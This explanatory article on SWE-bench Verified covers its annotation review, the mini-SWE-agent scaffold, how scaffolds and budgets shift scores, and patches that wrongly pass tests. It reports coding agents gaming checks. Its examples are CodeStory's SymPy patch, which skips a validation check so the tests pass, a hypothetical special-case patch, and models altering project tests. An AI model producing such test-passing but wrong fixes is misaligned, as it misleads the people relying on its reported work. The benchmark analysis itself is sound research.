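The annotators' questions about the tests, under the heading "False Negatives", concerned good patches that the tests might reject. The instructions barely covered bad patches that the tests might accept. Label 3 mentions tests that are too broad, and an annotator could report an easily fooled test as another major fault. But the instructions didn't tell annotators to think of a wrong patch and check whether it would pass, which is why the kernS test, with its single input, got a perfect rating. *Separating signal from noise*, OpenAI's later review of coding benchmarks, states a broader aim that includes making sure that successes "reflect complete and valid solutions".

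Reviewers who read the tests can also miss problems that show up when the tests run. In *TDD-Bench Verified*, Ahmed, Hirzel and colleagues (2024) wanted to reuse the 500 tasks to study how well models write tests. They set aside 7 tasks whose environment they couldn't recreate. For the rest, they ran only the tests that the developers had added or changed, before and after the gold patch. They dropped another 44 because these tests didn't go from failing to passing or didn't run any line the gold patch had changed. The official grader runs whole test files, so a task can fail this check and still have a working FAIL_TO_PASS test. But a test that never runs the repaired code is weak evidence of a repair, and three annotators had accepted each of the 44 tasks.

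The annotators also had limited knowledge of the projects. OpenAI gave them time to get to know each codebase but didn't require earlier experience with it. Someone new to Django might call an issue unclear when any regular contributor would know what to do, or overlook a second valid solution that the tests would reject. The strict rule doesn't protect against the second mistake if all three annotators lack the same knowledge.

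Some unfair tasks passed the review. In 2025, Brand and Denain examined by hand 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five agents on the SWE-bench leaderboard had resolved. Using deliberately strict criteria, they judged 14 of the 40 invalid, and from this they estimated that between 5% and 10% of the 500 tasks were faulty. OpenAI's later audit also found faults. METR had maintainers review 31 patches covering 27 issues and found only one issue where the grader had rejected a valid patch. These checks used different samples, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

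Even a perfect review would have changed what the benchmark measures. Brand and Denain point out that the screening favours clearly written issues, even over some that an engineer could have solved with more context. In ordinary work, requests are often vague, and engineers have to find out what the person wants. The scikit-learn developers did this when they discussed what to do about the copy option, and the review removed that task.

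## mini-SWE-agent: one small program for every model

After the 2024 review, everyone could test on the same 500 tasks, but each company still chose its own scaffold, so a higher score could mean a better model or just a better program around it. In July 2025 the SWE-bench team released mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold with as few parts as possible, which the team has since used to compare models.

The figure of about 100 lines covers only the Python class that controls the agent. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the whole package at about 9,000 lines, including the code that starts containers and connects to different companies' models.

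### A loop with one tool

SWE-bench printed the class in full in August 2025. In simplified form, it works like this:

```
history = instructions + issue text
repeat:
    if steps = 250 or cost ≥ $3: stop, with no patch
    reply   = model(history)
    command = the one command in reply
    output  = result of running command in a new process
    if output starts with the submission marker:
        patch = the rest of output; stop
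    history = history + reply + output
```

The model's only tool is bash, the standard Linux command line, used to search files, edit them and start programs. At each step the model writes its reasoning and one command. The program runs the command in the task's container, then adds the output and a return code, a number that is 0 if the command succeeded, to the history. If the output reaches 10,000 characters, the program keeps the first 5,000 and the last 5,000 and adds advice on getting a shorter result. If a reply contains no command or more than one, or if a command runs for over 60 seconds, the program adds an error message and the loop continues.

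Because each command runs in a new process, changing directory in one command has no effect on the next. Most earlier agents kept a single shell session open. According to mini-SWE-agent's *FAQ*, this meant that the scaffold had no sure way to detect when a command had finished, and one bad command could kill the session. Separate processes avoid both problems, and the model only has to change to the directory it needs at the start of a command.

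The program never shortens the history, so the saved trajectory is exactly what the model read. That makes runs easy to study but long runs expensive, because the model receives the whole history again at every step. If the first messages contain P tokens and each step adds a tokens, a run of n steps uses this many input tokens:

nP + a · n(n − 1)/2

With P = 2,000 and a = 700, a run of 20 steps uses 173,000 tokens and a run of 40 steps uses 626,000, so doubling the number of steps multiplies the total by 3.6. The price usually rises by less, because many providers charge less for text they have just processed.

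The default instructions in version 1 call for a fix that is "general and consistent with the codebase" and forbid changes to tests and configuration files. They recommend that the model read the relevant files, write a script that reproduces the bug, edit the code, run the script again and then test unusual cases. Much of the remaining text explains how to format a command.

A run that reaches 250 steps or $3 ends without a patch, even if the model has already repaired the code. The team's earlier scaffold, SWE-agent, submitted whatever edits existed when a run reached its spending limit.

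### An imagined run on the kernS task

The SymPy bug from earlier, in which kernS crashes on "(2*x)/(x-1)", shows what this looks like in practice. A model might proceed as follows:

1. It searches for the function with `grep -rn "def kernS" sympy`. The output gives a file, sympify.py, and a line number.
2. It prints that part of the file and sees that the function sets kern only under certain conditions but reads it regardless.
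3. It writes the user's example into a new file, reproduce.py, and runs it. The output shows the reported error, with return code 1.
4. It changes the faulty lines with sed, a program that edits files from the command line. The return code is 0 and there is no other output.
5. It runs reproduce.py again, which now prints 2*x/(x - 1).
6. It tries similar inputs, such as "(3*x)/(x-1)", and runs SymPy's existing tests for sympify.py.
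7. It deletes reproduce.py and submits.

The sed command in the fourth step prints nothing and returns 0 whether or not it finds text to replace, so the model has to look at the file or run the script to check that the edit worked.

The sixth step matters because the fifth would not expose a false pass like the special-case patch described earlier.

To submit, the model issues a fixed command that prints a marker and then all changes to the repository. The program takes everything after the marker as the patch. These changes include new files, so reproduce.py would be in the patch if the model didn't delete it. The grader would probably still mark the task resolved, though a maintainer would want the file removed.

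Runs in SWE-agent followed a similar pattern. The paper *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) looked at the 286 tasks from the original SWE-bench that GPT-4 Turbo resolved. All of these runs began by reproducing the bug or searching for its cause, and from the fifth step on, the most common actions were editing a file and running Python.

### The tools that SWE-agent had

Yang and colleagues designed SWE-agent on the theory that language models need an interface designed for them, much as programmers work better in a code editor than on a bare command line. Its search commands listed up to 50 results; if there were more, they returned a message to narrow the search. A file viewer showed 100 lines at a time. To edit, the model gave a range of line numbers and the new text, and the viewer then displayed the result. SWE-agent checked each edit with a linter, a program that finds errors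 in code, and discarded edits that introduced serious mistakes such as wrong indentation. It also reduced all but the last five outputs in the history to one line each.

Yang and colleagues tested which of these parts mattered by changing them one at a time and running GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite.

| Version of the scaffold | Resolved |
|---|---|
| Complete SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No example run in the instructions | 16.3% |
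| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Edits not checked for errors | 15.0% |
| Full history kept | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Plain shell, with an example run | 11.0% |
| Plain shell, without one | 7.3% |

One percentage point is only three tasks here, so the smaller differences may be luck. Without the edit command, SWE-agent did no better than the plain shell, even though the model still had the search commands and the viewer. A badly designed tool could also be worse than none. When search results appeared one at a time, the model tended to go through all of them and used up its budget.

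Even with the linter, GPT-4 Turbo struggled to edit code. In 51.7% of its runs on the original tasks, at least one edit failed the check. The model had a 90.5% chance of eventually getting an edit right, but this fell to 57.2% after one failed attempt.

mini-SWE-agent drops all of these tools and keeps the full history. Lieret and Jimenez (2026), in *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, explain that models became more capable within a year and no longer needed much of this help. A bare shell also needs no extra software in each task's container. And researchers who train models with it are less likely to end up with a model that works well only with one scaffold's special commands.

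The scores partly support the first claim. GPT-4 Turbo scored 11% on SWE-bench Lite with a plain shell, while mini-SWE-agent reached 65% on Verified in 2025. The two sets of tasks differ, so the scores can't be compared directly, but the second shows that a strong model can solve many of the tasks without special tools. Such tools might still have helped. In figures collected by Guo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 64.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 72.4% in SWE-agent.

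### What changed in version 2

Version 1 finds the command by searching the model's reply for a specially marked block of text. Version 2 uses tool calling, in which the reply has a separate field for the command. Version 2 also no longer sets the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Version 1 sets it to 0 where it can, so the model nearly always chooses the most likely next token.

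SWE-bench warns that scores from the two versions are not necessarily comparable. A model that often broke version 1's format rules wasted steps on error messages, so it could gain points in version 2 without being better at repairing code. The size of this effect would be easy to measure, since EvalScope, another evaluation program, can pass commands either way. Repeated runs probably also vary more at the providers' default temperatures.

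The leaderboard lists the version number for each result. The team says that within a version it only fixes faults and clarifies the instructions, and doesn't tune the scaffold for higher scores.

Other researchers choose their own settings. *CrossSWE* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several repositories, allows 300 steps and $10 per task. *ProgramBench* (2026), in which models rebuild whole programs, sets no cost limit and allows three minutes per command. The limits vary even on Verified. Vals AI reports an average cost of $4.00 per task for Mistral Medium 3.5, which would hardly be possible with a $3 limit.

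### The same scaffold, run by two groups

SWE-bench calls its comparison of models in mini-SWE-agent "Bash Only", and its front page now shows this comparison by default for Verified. Willison reports the ten best scores from a run of then-current models in February 2026. Vals AI has also tested those ten models in mini-SWE-agent, and comparing the two sets of scores gives a rough idea of how much a score depends on who runs the test.

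| Model | SWE-bench's run | Vals AI's run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8% | 75.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% | 74.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.6% | 78.2% |
| GLM-5 | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.8% | 70.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.4% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.8% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% | 66.6% |

The two scores differ by 2.1 points on average and by as much as 3.4. Claude Opus 4.6 comes fourth in one column and first in the other. Some of this is luck, but the settings also differ. SWE-bench ran most of these models at high reasoning effort, which makes them think for longer, while Vals AI used each provider's default settings with the highest possible token limit. A lead of one or two points therefore means little unless the same group tested both models the same way.

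Costs differ far more than scores. The table shows some of Vals AI's results from its final list of September 2026, all in mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | Resolved | Cost per task | Cost of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | $1.29 | $645 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | $0.10 | $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | $1.15 | $575 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | $2.05 | $1,025 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.0% | $0.04 | $20 |
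| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 88.8% | $0.01 | $5 |
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | $0.27 | $135 |

Claude Opus 5 resolved three more tasks than DeepSeek V4 Pro at about 13 times the cost. GPT-5.6 Luna resolved 120 more tasks than GPT-5, a model from August 2025, at about a seventh of the cost.

### What a failed attempt costs

Average costs like these depend heavily on the limits, as Kilian Lieret of the SWE-bench team showed in August 2025. He ran GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano in mini-SWE-agent and found that "agents succeed fast, but fail slowly". An agent stops once it finds and submits the fix, so one that doesn't find it may keep trying until it reaches a limit.

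Suppose an agent resolves 65% of tasks at 10 cents each and spends the full $3 limit on each of the rest. Its average cost is $1.12 per task. With a limit of $1, the average would fall to about 42 cents and the score would stay the same. Real agents often submit a wrong patch well before the limit, so lowering it usually saves less.

Lieret therefore compared the models at every possible step limit, counting a task as resolved only if the agent had submitted within the limit. The GPT-5 models gained little after 30 steps, and he advised against running them for more than 50. Claude Sonnet 4 kept improving until about 100. A 30-step limit would have favoured GPT-5, although its final score was about the same as Claude Sonnet 4's.

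GPT-5 was somewhat cheaper than Sonnet 4. GPT-5-mini scored about 5 points lower than GPT-5 at less than a fifth of the cost, and Lieret considered it the best value. GPT-5-mini's full run cost $18, or 3.6 cents per task, and took an hour and a half. GPT-5-nano cost at most about 1.5 cents per task, but on a sample of 50 tasks it resolved only 16, half as many as GPT-5-mini.

### Switching models between steps

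Later that month, Lieret changed one line of the program so that it picked GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 at random before each step. The instructions stayed the same. Because the program keeps a single history, each model received the other's reasoning and commands as if they were its own earlier work.

SWE-bench (2025) reports that the pair scored higher than either model alone. In a second run, the two models took turns, and the agent resolved 333 of the 500 tasks (66.6%), again more than either model alone. Each task cost about 30 cents, roughly midway between the costs of the two models on their own. The agent also tended to finish early, as GPT-5 does on its own, probably because either model could end an attempt by submitting.

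Lieret tried other combinations on a random sample of 50 tasks.

| Models | Resolved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 | 39 |
| GPT-5, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33 |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 31 |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano | 20 |
| Sonnet 4 alone | 33 |
| GPT-5 alone | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 29 |
| GPT-5-nano alone | 16 |

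Only one of the five combinations beat its best member. It led by six tasks in 50, but on all 500 tasks the alternating run beat Sonnet 4's leaderboard result by only about eight, or 1.6 points. That is less than the typical gap between two groups' runs of the same model. Two full runs had the same outcome, which makes a small benefit plausible but doesn't establish it. These results give no reason to think that mixing models helps in general.

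The more secure finding is that the models could work together. One could continue the other's half-finished repair without any special handover procedure, and the score did not drop.

### Is the same scaffold a fair one?

*ProgramBench* argues that because mini-SWE-agent has no hand-made tools or prompts that could favour a particular model, differences in performance should come from the models themselves. Vals AI uses it for the same reason, but acknowledges that a better scaffold may exist for any given model. A shared scaffold guards well against one kind of unfairness, where a company with a large engineering team can spend months on a scaffold for its own model and a small laboratory can't.

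But giving every model the same tool is neutral only if they are all equally used to it. Vals AI observes that models with high scores tend to be good with bash. A model that relied on a special editing tool in training can't use it here, and may lose points for clumsy sed commands even when it understands the bug.

Results on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, provide some evidence for this. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, OpenAI's models consistently did better in Codex, the company's own coding product, than in Terminus 2, a bare-shell scaffold like mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in Terminus 2, just behind Claude Opus 4.5 at 51.4%, but moved ahead with 54.7% in Codex.

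Products also did better than mini-SWE-agent in Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, which tests how well models answer questions about code. GPT-5.4 scored 40.8 in Codex and 36.3 in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored higher in Anthropic's Claude Code, but by less. A buyer who saw only the mini-SWE-agent scores would have underestimated both products.

On Verified, however, Vals AI found that GPT-5.5 scored higher in mini-SWE-agent (82.6%) than in Codex (76.4%), and that Claude Opus 4.8 also did better in mini-SWE-agent than in Claude Code. So the bash-only leaderboard doesn't always understate what products achieve, and adding a fixed number of points to its scores wouldn't correct for the difference.

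## One model in several scaffolds

In 2024, the choice of scaffold could matter as much as the choice of model. In the leaderboard results that OpenAI examined, GPT-4's scores on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% (about 8 tasks) with an early scaffold based on file retrieval to 28.3% (about 85 tasks) with one called CodeR. OpenAI concluded that it had to keep testing a model after training, because a better scaffold might reveal abilities that earlier tests had missed.

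Newer models also showed large gaps between scaffolds. GPT-4o scored 23.2% in SWE-agent and 38.8% in Agentless, according to the June 2026 survey by Guo and colleagues. But it scored 33.2% when OpenAI ran it in Agentless with default settings, so scores can differ even when the model and scaffold are the same.

Brand and Denain report a still wider gap for DeepSeek R1-0528, which scored 33% in their set-up and 57.6% in DeepSeek's own test with Agentless. Their set-up used SWE-agent's tools, and they noticed that some models often failed to call them correctly, which ended the attempt. Such a low score may reflect the format of the tools more than the model's ability to repair code.

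### Checking the survey's figures

Guo and colleagues collected results for many pairs of models and scaffolds. Their table sometimes puts two models in one row, so the version below separates them. A dash means the survey gives no score.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands | "SWE-agent + tools" | Developer's own score | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | – | 63.2% | 63.7% | 10.9 |
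| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 70.4% | 72.4% | 72.7% | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | – | 73.2% | – | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% | – | 80.9% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.8% | – | – | 80.0% | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | – | – | 76.2% | 2.0 |

The label "SWE-agent + tools" is probably wrong, as is the earlier description of Claude Sonnet 4's 72.4% as a SWE-agent result. These scores look like Anthropic's own leaderboard submissions. Under the same label, the survey lists 49.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score Anthropic published for its own scaffold. *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) describes the leaderboard entry "Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet" as Anthropic's official one. Anthropic's scaffold gives the model a bash tool and an editing tool that replaces text only if it occurs exactly once in the file.

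If so, the table contains fewer different scaffolds than it seems to, but there are other results for Claude Sonnet 4. *Moatless Tools*, a hobby project, reports 70.8%, and a company called Bloop says it reached 71% with a bash tool, an editing tool and a limit of 70 steps. Every scaffold here except mini-SWE-agent scored between 70.4% and 72.7%. Mini-SWE-agent may have scored lower because it has no editing tool, and Bloop says Anthropic had trained Claude to use one.

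The survey also reports a 20-point range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 33.6% in SWE-agent to 53.6% in a scaffold called PatchPilot. Most of this range comes from a difference between two versions of the model. The lowest score belongs to the June 2024 version, and Anthropic released a better one under the same name in October. In Anthropic's scaffold, the update alone raised the score from 33% to 49%, according to a summary of its post. Without the June result, the survey's range shrinks to 4.6 points. A poor set-up could still lower the score a lot, though. HAL, a Princeton leaderboard, lists the October version at 38.0%.

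Vals AI ran Gemini 3 Pro in mini-SWE-agent and got 76.4%, slightly more than Google reported, so the model's 2-point gap does not appear in that run. Guo and colleagues attribute the 2-to-4-point advantage of developers' scores to the developers' own scaffolds, but two groups' scores for the same model differ by about 2 points on average even when both use mini-SWE-agent.

### Do newer models depend less on the scaffold?

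For Anthropic's models, the range in the table falls from 10.9 points to 4.1. We can extend the comparison to later models by setting developers' scores against Vals AI's runs in mini-SWE-agent. There's An AI For That lists most of the developers' scores. The GPT-5.2 score comes from Steel, another site that collects results, and the last two are the company figures given earlier.

| Model | Developer's score | Vals AI, mini-SWE-agent | Difference in points |
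|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.4% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 75.8% | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 78.2% | 2.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2% | 74.2% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 78.8% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 82.0% | 5.6 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 80.4% | 68.8% | 11.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 97.0% | −1.0 |

Developers report nearly equal scores for six of these models, from 80.0% to 80.9%. In mini-SWE-agent, the same models' scores range from 68.8% to 78.8%.

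The gap closes only for the two strongest models, which resolve nearly every task. A model at 95% has 25 tasks left to gain, so no scaffold could help it much on this benchmark. A model's strength may matter more than its age in determining how much the scaffold changes its score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* finds that scaffolds affect weaker models more, with effects of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The results listed in Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* fit this pattern. Across SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.5 varies by 1.2 points and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 7.6.

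The choice of scaffold makes more difference on harder tasks. In *SWE-Doctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models on the 436 bug-fixing tasks in Verified and on 107 from the harder SWE-bench Pro. Their scaffold writes a test for each behaviour the issue asks for, runs the tests in a debugger, and gives the findings to mini-SWE-agent. It beat plain mini-SWE-agent by an average of 2.0 points on Verified and 8.9 on Pro. The researchers were testing their own scaffold, but it did better with all five models on both benchmarks. It cost $0.43 per Verified task, compared with $0.23 for plain mini-SWE-agent.

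Adding specialised tools to a scaffold doesn't always help. In a preliminary experiment on 100 Verified tasks, mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.4 resolved 74. Guo, Liu and colleagues then replaced the agent's own step for reproducing the bug with each of three specialised test generators, and it resolved 71, 71 and 73. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but a generated test did mislead the agent on one Django task. Django displayed Chinese characters as codes on two kinds of page, and the test covered only one of them. The agent fixed that kind, saw the test pass and submitted its patch without fixing the other.

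### Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code

Scaffolds also change from week to week. Qwen Code, a coding agent that Alibaba develops for its Qwen models, averaged ten releases a week in its first months. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases with one model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct. The researchers ran the model on their own server so that no provider could change it during the experiment. Each release attempted the same 50 Verified tasks twice, with a limit of ten minutes per attempt.

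The resolve rate averaged 30.5% and ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend. Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. Tool calls also tended to rise, ranging from 6.9 to 14.3 per task. Newer releases started with a prompt about 8% longer and took 18% more turns. The scaffold resends the whole history at every turn, so these increases compound.

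This can happen suddenly. Version 0.1.5 came out a day after version 0.1.4 and resolved the same 26% of tasks, but used 52% more tokens. The developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the scaffold presents tool output to the model. Their automated tests all passed because they checked whether the software worked, not how well the agent performed.

How much can two runs establish? The two runs of a release agreed on 87.7% of tasks, so about six of the 50 verdicts changed when nothing else did. Ben Sghaier and colleagues take this agreement as confirmation that the scaffold caused the differences between releases, but the same number can be used to estimate the role of luck. If pᵢ is the chance of resolving task i, two runs disagree on it with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). An average disagreement of 0.123 means that pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) averages 0.0615. Each release's score is a mean over 100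 attempts, so its standard deviation from luck alone is:

√(0.0615 / 100) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points

If all 35 releases were equally good, their best and worst scores would still typically differ by about 10 points. The observed range of 16 points suggests that some releases were better, but a gap of 3 or 4 points between two releases is weak evidence that one is better than the other.

The lack of a trend is also weak evidence that development brought no improvement. The rank correlation between release order and resolve rate was 0.21, where 1 would mean that every release beat the one before. With only 35 releases, the true value could plausibly be between about −0.1 and 0.5. The ten-minute limit may have held back newer releases, which took more turns. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives 39% as the highest resolve rate, reached early on, but elsewhere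 gives 39.4% for the later version 0.4.1, which is impossible with 100 attempts.

The evidence for a rise in token use is much stronger, with a correlation of 0.74. The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Updates made this scaffold use considerably more tokens, and any gain in resolved tasks was too small or too irregular to detect with two runs.

### Budgets, prompts and repeated attempts

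Some differences in score between scaffolds come from how much work the agent does. This may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did better in mini-SWE-agent than in their developers' own products, Claude Code and Codex, when Vals AI tested them. The Claude Code runs cost about a third as much as those in mini-SWE-agent and took a quarter of the time, and the Codex runs cost about half as much. Spending can't explain everything, since GPT-5.5 did no better in Factory, another coding product, than in Codex, even though the Factory runs cost 83% as much as those in mini-SWE-agent.

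Scores also depend on the model's reasoning effort. According to Guo and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent with extended thinking and 74.4% at medium effort, a difference three times the gap between mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands for this model. The programming interface can also affect scores. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on Verified from using its newer interface.

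Prompt changes seem to affect strong models less. Anthropic published a score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* lists 81.42% for the same model with a modified prompt, a difference of about three tasks.

A scaffold can also attempt each task several times and submit only one of the patches. A selector, which may be another model or a set of tests that the agent wrote, chooses which. It can't use the hidden tests, so it may choose badly. For k independent attempts at a task with success probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

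1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.4 and five attempts, this is 92%. Real gains are smaller because a model tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly. In *SWE-Doctor*, mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.4-mini attempted 50 SWE-bench Pro tasks five times each. It resolved 42.4% of the tasks on average and 58.0% at least once. A selector that chose at random would score about 42.4%, and a perfect one would score 58.0%, at roughly five times the cost of a single attempt.

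SWE-bench's full leaderboard includes such systems alongside simple loops. Brand and Denain recommend using single-attempt scores, which are closer to what users of a coding product experience. Repeated attempts don't guarantee a high rank. Bloop's *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half the steps* reports that most agents built on Claude 4 failed to beat Anthropic's simple scaffold, even when they combined several attempts.

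### Epoch AI's upgrade

On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI replaced its scaffold, changed the test environments and raised its token limits, then retested its most important models. It reported in its changelog that performance improved "significantly". The models were the same, so the improvement came from the set-up, but the scaffold's share is unknown because Epoch AI changed all three parts at once. Its default graph now leaves out the older results, which would otherwise make the upgrade look like progress in AI.

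The new scaffold is still a simple loop. It offers bash and two editing tools, one in the style of Anthropic's and one in the style of OpenAI's, so that a model is more likely to have one in a familiar format. The prompt includes an instruction not to change the tests. Epoch AI found this instruction important because a model might otherwise rename a method and update the project's tests to match. That could be sensible programming, but the code would fail the hidden tests.

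Each attempt may use 2 million tokens of new input and output, plus 20 million tokens that the provider has already processed and stored. The scaffold shows the model its remaining budget after every turn. A model that exceeds a limit has to submit its current work, whereas mini-SWE-agent would submit nothing. Epoch AI has seen models reach these limits only when something went badly wrong, such as an endless loop.

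The upgrade did not bring Epoch AI's scores up to the developers' level. gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 scored 68% in Epoch AI's scaffold, compared with OpenAI's 76.3%, and that GPT-5.2 scored 74%. Vals AI ran the same two models in mini-SWE-agent and got 69.8% and 75.8%. The two independent groups used different simple scaffolds, but their scores for each model were within 2 points of each other and well below OpenAI's.

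### 477, 484, 489 or 500 tasks

Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks. The other 16 don't work reliably on its machines, for example because their tests need internet access. OpenAI and Anthropic have also left tasks out of some of their evaluations.

Suppose a model resolves a share r of the n tasks that were run, and would have resolved a share q of the omitted ones. Its score on all 500 would be:

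R = (n · r + (500 − n) · q) / 500

The omission therefore raises the score by (500 − n)/500 × (r − q). If the omitted tasks are as hard as the rest, q = r and the score stays the same. The table shows the two extremes, in which the model would have failed or resolved every omitted task.

| Result | Tasks run | Reported score | If all omitted tasks fail | If all omitted tasks pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
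| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic | 489 | 63.7% | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.2, Epoch AI | 484 | 74% | 71.6% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5, OpenAI | 477 | 74.9% | 71.5% | 76.1% |

Brand and Denain also give the 62.3% in the first row as the score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the same set of resolved tasks has been reported as two different percentages. They report that a custom scaffold raised the score to 70.2%, a gain of 7.9 points. If the 70.2% also left out 11 tasks, the gain was only 6.5 points.

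Such differences can distort estimates of progress. When OpenAI argued in February 2026 that improvement had slowed, it pointed to a rise in the best score from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The 74.9% was GPT-5's score on 477 of the 500 tasks. Depending on how it would have done on the other 23, the rise on the full set could have been from 4.8 to 9.4 points.

The real effect is probably much smaller than these extremes. Omitting Epoch AI's 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and only if the model resolved all the other tasks and none of these. But 11 of the 16 had each been solved by at least one run on SWE-bench's bash-only leaderboard. When Epoch AI recalculated GPT-5 Mini's leaderboard score without the 16 tasks, it moved only from 59.9% to 59.8%. Still, less than a point separates first place from third in the final rankings, so even a few omitted tasks could change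 the order at the top.

### Dividing a score between model and scaffold

When two results differ in both the model and the scaffold, the scores alone can't show how much each contributed to the difference. Four results from the survey allow an attempt to separate the two effects, assuming that "SWE-agent + tools" means Anthropic's scaffold.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gain from the newer model |
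|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 52.8% | 64.9% | 12.1 points |
| Anthropic's scaffold | 63.2% | 72.4% | 9.2 points |
| Gain from Anthropic's scaffold | 10.4 points | 7.5 points | |

Moving from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in mini-SWE-agent to Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's scaffold adds 19.6 points. The model change accounts for 12.1 of those points if it comes first, but only 9.2 if the scaffold changes first. The two figures differ because Anthropic's scaffold helps the older model more, and neither is more correct.

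A resolve rate therefore measures a model and scaffold together, under particular limits and on a particular set of tasks. That is useful to someone choosing a finished product. To compare models, researchers need results in a shared scaffold, and preferably in more than one, because the size of the gap between models depends on the scaffold. When two rival companies announce scores, each usually reports one score for its own model in its own scaffold, which covers only two of the four combinations of model and scaffold.

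## Wrong patches that pass the tests

SymPy can represent points in the plane, but it doesn't allow imaginary coordinates. In the task sympy-22714, the check for them rejected a valid point. A user had turned off a setting called evaluate, which normally makes SymPy work out expressions as it processes them. When they then created the point (1, 2), they got the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although both coordinates were integers.

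The check behind this error calls a function, `im`, which returns the imaginary part of a number. SymPy raises the error if Python treats the result as true. The imaginary part of 1 is 0, which counts as false. But with `evaluate` off, `im` returns an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true whatever the number is. The developers changed the condition so that SymPy raises the error only when it can determine that the imaginary part isn't zero. An agent called CodeStory put the whole check under a new line, `if evaluate:`, so the check no longer runs when `evaluate` is off.

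Each patch makes the user's example work. But with CodeStory's patch, SymPy also accepts `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is the imaginary unit. SymPy should reject this point, as it did before the patch. The patch skips the check for imaginary coordinates only when `evaluate=False`, so only a test with both an imaginary coordinate and that setting could have exposed the fault. The graded tests include no such test, and the grader marked the task resolved.

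*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) uses this patch as its main example of a false pass. The patch has the same weakness as the imagined kernS patch with its special case, but a real agent wrote it and got credit for it. Several groups have tried to measure how often false passes occur, and their estimates range from about 2% to over 30% of passing patches. Most of that spread comes from differences in how they looked for wrong patches and what they counted as wrong.

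### Reading the patches

The most direct way to find wrong patches is to read the ones that pass the tests and judge them. Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, did this for patches from SWE-agent with GPT-4. Three of them independently compared each patch with the gold patch, and the whole group discussed any disagreements. Most of their work concerns the original 2,294 tasks, but they also give counts for Verified.

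| Judgement | Original set | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fix | 32 | 14 |
| Incomplete fix | 37 | 11 |
| Changes other files or functions than the gold patch | 9 | 0 |
| Solution given in the issue or its comments | 82 | 37 |
| Correct | 91 | 50 |
| All passing patches | 251 | 112 |

Aleithan and colleagues blame weak tests for the patches in the first three rows, which make up 31.1% of the passing patches on the original set and 22.3% on Verified. OpenAI's review had hardly looked for tests that were too easy to pass.

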